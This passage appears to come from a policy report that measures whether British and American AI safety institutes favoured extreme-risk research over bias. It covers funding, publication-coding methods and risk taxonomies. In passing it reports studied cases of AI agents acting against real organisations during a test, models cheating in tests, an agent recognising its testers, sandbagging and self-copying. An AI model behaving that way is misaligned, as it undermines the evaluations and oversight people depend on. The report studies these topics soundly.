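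Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, examined 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. The documents gave more attention to security, robustness and governance than to most socioeconomic and environmental risks. But they also rarely discussed the dangers of many AI agents interacting, a subject that interests safety researchers, so the findings do not show that one research tradition prevailed over the other. Hung and colleagues treated the six years as a single period, so their figures cannot show whether attention shifted after the institute opened. They also left out general laws, including most of the law on discrimination.

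### Displaced, divided up or never well funded

Few of the available budgets are for bias alone, which makes them hard to compare.

| Body or scheme | Money | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness Innovation Challenge | Just over £465,000 in total | Reducing bias in AI |
| UK assurance fund | £11 million in total | Checking AI systems for any risk |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | About £17 million a year | All discrimination and human rights work |
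| UK institute | £66 million a year | Research on frontier AI |
| US institute | $10 million a year | Testing and standards for advanced AI |

Research on AI bias was never well funded in Britain. The safety institute was funded with new money, not money taken from bias research. Ministers could have spent some of the new money on bias but chose not to.

The stronger version of the displacement argument is that ministers can attend to only a few subjects, and a summit on extreme risks makes other problems seem less urgent. When ministers renamed the institute, Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact told The Independent the change was "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He feared that decisions about training data would be left to the largest internet platforms. The closure of the CDEI's board supports the displacement argument, but nobody has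 shown that its members would have gained more money or influence without the taskforce.

The argument that other bodies hold the legal powers is weakest for unreleased models, because regulators rarely see them. The British institute already had a test that it could have developed for those models. In the US, choosing different safety staff would have made little difference to research on bias, because NIST already employed people who studied it and the White House turned against the subject anyway.

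## Counting publications by type of risk

Few public budgets separate work on bias from work on other AI risks, but publications are easier to sort by subject. If an institute published twenty studies of loss of control and none of discrimination, that would be some evidence of its priorities, whatever ministers and critics claimed. But the result depends heavily on which publications a researcher counts and how the researcher sorts them.

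### How to code a set of publications

The researcher needs a full list of an institute's publications, because a selection of well-known papers would favour whatever interested journalists. They must also decide whether to count each post or each paper as one publication. For example, a single AI Security Institute post about the NeurIPS conference in November 2025 described several papers, including one on filtering harmful material out of training data and a review of 445 tests of language models.

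The next step is to write down the categories and the rules for borderline cases before sorting any publications. An institute's own team labels are a poor substitute because one label can cover several types of risk. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber and Autonomous Systems* page lists both simulated cyberattacks and RepliBench, which tests whether a model could copy itself. By late November 2026, the institute had labelled 14 posts "Red Team". Half are about defences against people who misuse or tamper with a model, and the other half are about models that misbehave by themselves or the monitors meant to catch them.

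Two people should then code the list separately and compare their answers. The percentage on which they agree is misleading, because they would sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

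Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 papers is about loss of control. Both say yes to 20 papers and no to 60, so they agree on 80%. They disagree about the other 20, and each coder says yes to ten of those. Each coder therefore says yes to 30% of all the papers. By chance, both would say yes to 9% (0.3 × 0.3) and no to 49% (0.7 × 0.7), so they would agree on 58%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

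The correction matters most when a subject is rare, as bias would be in the British institute's output. If each coder finds five papers about bias among the 100, but only two of those papers are the same, the coders agree on 94% of the list but kappa is only 0.37.

Raters often disagree. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four people independently classified 87 requirements in the EU's AI Act. Agreement scores for pairs of raters included 0.46 and 0.83, so some raters read the same legal text quite differently.

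Researchers increasingly use a language model for the first reading. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, used GPT-5.2 to read company documents passage by passage, identify any risks they acknowledged and quote the supporting words. A person then checked its answers against the original documents. This is much faster than having two people code the documents, but a reviewer who sees the model's answer first is not an independent second coder and may accept a doubtful classification.

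### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Many of these studies take their categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks that researchers have described in papers and reports. The repository has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. It holds more than 1,600 risks, according to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), which used the repository's categories to examine OpenAI's safety policy.

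| Domain | Examples |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Worse results for some groups, hateful content |
| Privacy and security | Leaks of personal data, attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | False or misleading output |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Cyberattacks, weapons, fraud |
| Human-computer interaction | Over-reliance on AI |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Job losses, concentration of power, carbon emissions |
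| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI that pursues its own goals, unreliable or opaque systems |

The seven domains are too broad for comparing the institutes. A study of a model that resists its developers and a study of a model that makes mistakes both belong in the last domain, although only the first is about loss of control. A researcher would need the subdomains to separate them.

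Few documents about AI risk cover every domain. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery and colleagues, 2024) reports that its source documents covered an average of 67% of its seven domains, leaving out more than two. One influential 2023 paper covered only three. An institute that ignores one or two domains is therefore not unusual, and critics of its priorities need to explain why it should have covered them.

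### Studies of policy documents and research papers

The MIT AI Risk Repository team applied these categories to government policy, using a language model to rate how well about 1,000 laws, standards and other documents covered each of the 24 subdomains. The documents most often covered security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failures, unreliable systems, privacy and lack of transparency. They least often covered the welfare of AI systems, interactions among many AI agents, economic and cultural devaluation, the centralisation of power and environmental harm.

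The team warned that the model tended to overestimate coverage in documents that used governance language, which may have inflated the figure for governance failures. Most of the documents were also American, and many were proposals rather than laws in force.

Hung and colleagues used the same ratings for their 2026 study of 684 US federal documents. A document scored 1 if it did not mention a risk, 2 if it mentioned the risk briefly, and 3 if it described specific measures in detail. They then calculated two figures for each risk:

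breadth = documents that mention the risk / all 684 documents

depth = documents that describe detailed measures / documents that mention the risk

For nearly every risk, depth was below one half. This distinction would be useful for studying the institutes, because a sentence about discrimination in a long report is very different from an experiment designed to measure it. The weak point is that the MIT researchers compared several language models with human experts on only six documents before using one on the full collection.

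Hung and colleagues also compared the documents with the views of 272 experts on which parts of the economy were most vulnerable. The documents covered finance and healthcare less than the experts' ratings would suggest. Comparisons like this help interpret counts, because the number of papers on a risk doesn't show how many there should have been.

Two other studies measured the gap between research on AI ethics and AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 that remained, 44.6% matched only safety keywords, 45.9% matched only ethics keywords and 9.5% matched both.

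In the study, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category, and 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics research. The same-category share was lower, at 71.2%, for papers linked by shared authors, which suggests that a few cross-disciplinary papers make the literature look more integrated than the researchers are. Even so, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields, so a recruit's publication record may not fit neatly into either field. The study excluded papers published only online, which probably removed more safety research than ethics research.

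The other study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), includes such papers. It compared 1,775 papers from two AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. One author read the titles and abstracts in random order and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk. Ethics papers were more often about injustice and harms that had already happened, while safety papers were more often about preventing harm from future capabilities. Transparency and weak governance were concerns in both fields.

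A language model then scored how far each paper dealt with the other field. It classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement" and only 32 papers as openly hostile. The first figure overstates how many papers avoid the other field on purpose. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scoring counts any paper that doesn't mention the other field, even a study of face recognition errors that has no particular reason to discuss AI takeover.

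Researchers also sorted AI companies' papers into nine approaches, covering 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or no papers on models deliberately trained to misbehave so that people can study them, on safety among many interacting agents, or on systems that are safe by design. They defined safe development as avoiding large-scale misuse and accidents, so readers cannot tell from their figures whether the companies neglected bias.

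No published study appears to classify the institutes' own output by type of risk. Araujo and colleagues came closest in 2024, when they described examples such as the American guidance on misuse and the British work on safety cases, but they did not count how many publications addressed each risk.

### An illustrative count of the institutes' publications

The count below was made for this report, to illustrate the method. The British sample starts with 104 posts on AISI's blog, dated from September 2023 to 26 October 2026, and follows five rules:

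1. Posts that AISI filed under "Organisation", mostly news of partnerships, grants and staff, are left out. Five of these 41 posts stay in because they report findings about particular models or agents.
2. Each remaining post gets one category, based on its title and summary.
3. A post that names a risk goes under that risk, even if it is mainly about how to test for it.
4. A post about tests for several risks goes under the risk that most of the tests concern.
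5. Work on defending against cyberattacks counts as misuse.

These rules leave 68 posts, none of them from 2023.

| Main subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to October | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 4 | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Loss of control, autonomy and alignment | 2 | 7 | 10 | 19 |
| Safeguards and model security | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Bias and social harms | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Testing methods and general work | 2 | 7 | 6 | 15 |
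| **Total** | **9** | **26** | **33** | **68** |

Loss of control accounts for 28% of the posts and misuse for 26%. The share for loss of control rose from 22% in 2024 to 30% in 2026, but the 2024 figure represents only two posts, and changes in the models over the period may also explain some of the rise. Two of the ten posts in 2026 concern the incident in which AI agents acted against real organisations during one of the institute's own tests. Staff from almost any background would have investigated that incident.

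Posts about bias and social harms made up 11% or 12% of the total every year, so the 2025 renaming did not visibly reduce their share. But the eight posts cover subjects such as persuasion, flattery, voting and work, and none mentions discrimination in its title or summary. Because the count is based on titles, it can easily miss small pieces of work. It leaves out the institute's two tests for bias from February 2024, because AISI described them in a general post about its approach to evaluations and filed that post under "Organisation".

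The ranking of misuse and loss of control depends on how one classifies safeguards research, which tests whether people can get past a model's protections or tamper with the model. Misuse leads by 26 posts to 19 if safeguards research counts as misuse, but trails by 18 to 19 if it counts as general safety work. The choice matters most in 2025, when misuse has nine posts with safeguards research and three without it, compared with seven for loss of control.

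Counting safeguards as misuse is more convincing for most of the eight posts. When the AI Security Institute advertised jobs in March 2025, it said its safeguards team existed to counter misuse and its control and alignment teams to counter loss of control. However, one post is about attackers who corrupt a model's training data, which could cause many kinds of failure, and the MIT categories put attacks on AI systems under privacy and security rather than misuse.

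The classification of two posts also affects the ranking. One describes models cheating in cyber tests, and the other describes an agent that worked out who was testing it. Both count here as loss of control, but they could reasonably count as work on testing methods. Moving them to that category would put misuse ahead of loss of control, by 18 posts to 17, regardless of how safeguards work was classified. Only one person coded the posts, so agreement between coders (kappa) could not be measured.

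The American sample is much smaller and less complete. It contains ten reports, draft guidelines and blog posts with known titles and dates, three of them joint work with Britain. The same rules give these results:

| Main subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Loss of control, autonomy and alignment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Safeguards and model security | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
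| Bias and social harms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Testing methods and general work | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | **3** | **3** | **4** | **10** |

The only item under loss of control is a CAISI post about models that cheat in tests of AI agents. Three of the four general items are evaluations of Chinese models, such as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which tests the model's security and compares its abilities with those of American rivals. Reports whose main purpose is to track foreign competition fit poorly into categories designed for risks, though they were among the administration's priorities.

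The American figures fit the other evidence that the US institute did little work on loss of control. But NIST's list of the institute's news had 21 items by May 2026, including a technical guide on the statistics of AI tests that is not in the sample. The sample is so small that one or two more documents would change the percentages considerably.

### What publication counts miss

Secrecy probably makes both institutes look less interested in weapons than they are. Only two posts in the British sample carry the label "Chem-Bio", both from 26 October 2026, although AISI was already testing models' chemical and biological abilities in May 2024. AISI also left this work out of its published research agenda.

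The White House's halt to public reports makes any gap in US publications after June 2026 hard to interpret. The halt was not complete, since the GLM-5.2 assessment came out on 8 July and a joint cyber test, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), followed later that month. But CAISI withheld the findings on Chinese models that Khanna complained about, and a count of publications would miss that work.

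Alignment theory is much easier to publish than research on weapons risks, because a proof about debate is of little use to someone building a weapon. Counting all of an institute's papers would therefore tend to exaggerate the share of its effort spent on theory. Counting AISI's blog posts understates that share, because its alignment team announced the debate safety case on LessWrong instead. The blog's 19 posts on loss of control include many tests of real models but almost none of the team's mathematical work.

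Publications also vary greatly in how much work they take. The institute's persuasion study, which involved more than 76,000 people, counts as one post, and so does the release of a tool for reading records of AI agents' work. Weighting publications by staff time would be better, but the institutes do not publish those figures.

Even a perfect count would not show who chose the topics. Ten posts on loss of control could reflect the researchers' own interests, a minister's instruction, or what companies allowed the institute to test.

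### Linking publications to staff

The most useful next step would be to connect each publication to the people who worked on it. Some of this information is already public. AISI names dozens of contributors to its 2025 trends report, including Irving, Leung and Summerfield, but it lists them alphabetically by first name, so the order doesn't show who proposed what. NIST's *Search Publications* page lists the eight people who wrote the US institute's March 2026 report on monitoring AI systems in use.

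A researcher could code everything staff published before they joined, using the same categories as for the institute's own work. They would also need to know when each person joined, when each project began and when the institute first advertised for someone to work on it. If a project on sandbagging began after a sandbagging specialist arrived, and no earlier plan or job advertisement mentioned the subject, the specialist probably brought it. If the advertisement came first, managers had already chosen the subject and hired someone with a matching background.

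Departures such as Irving's would help too, provided funding and mandate stayed the same. Researchers would have to allow for delays, since a paper can appear months after its authors leave.

Records of rejected proposals would be the most valuable data, because published work doesn't show whether nobody at an institute suggested a study of discrimination or several people did and their managers refused. The records would be especially useful if they included who made each decision and whether the reason was the mandate, the cost or a lack of interest.
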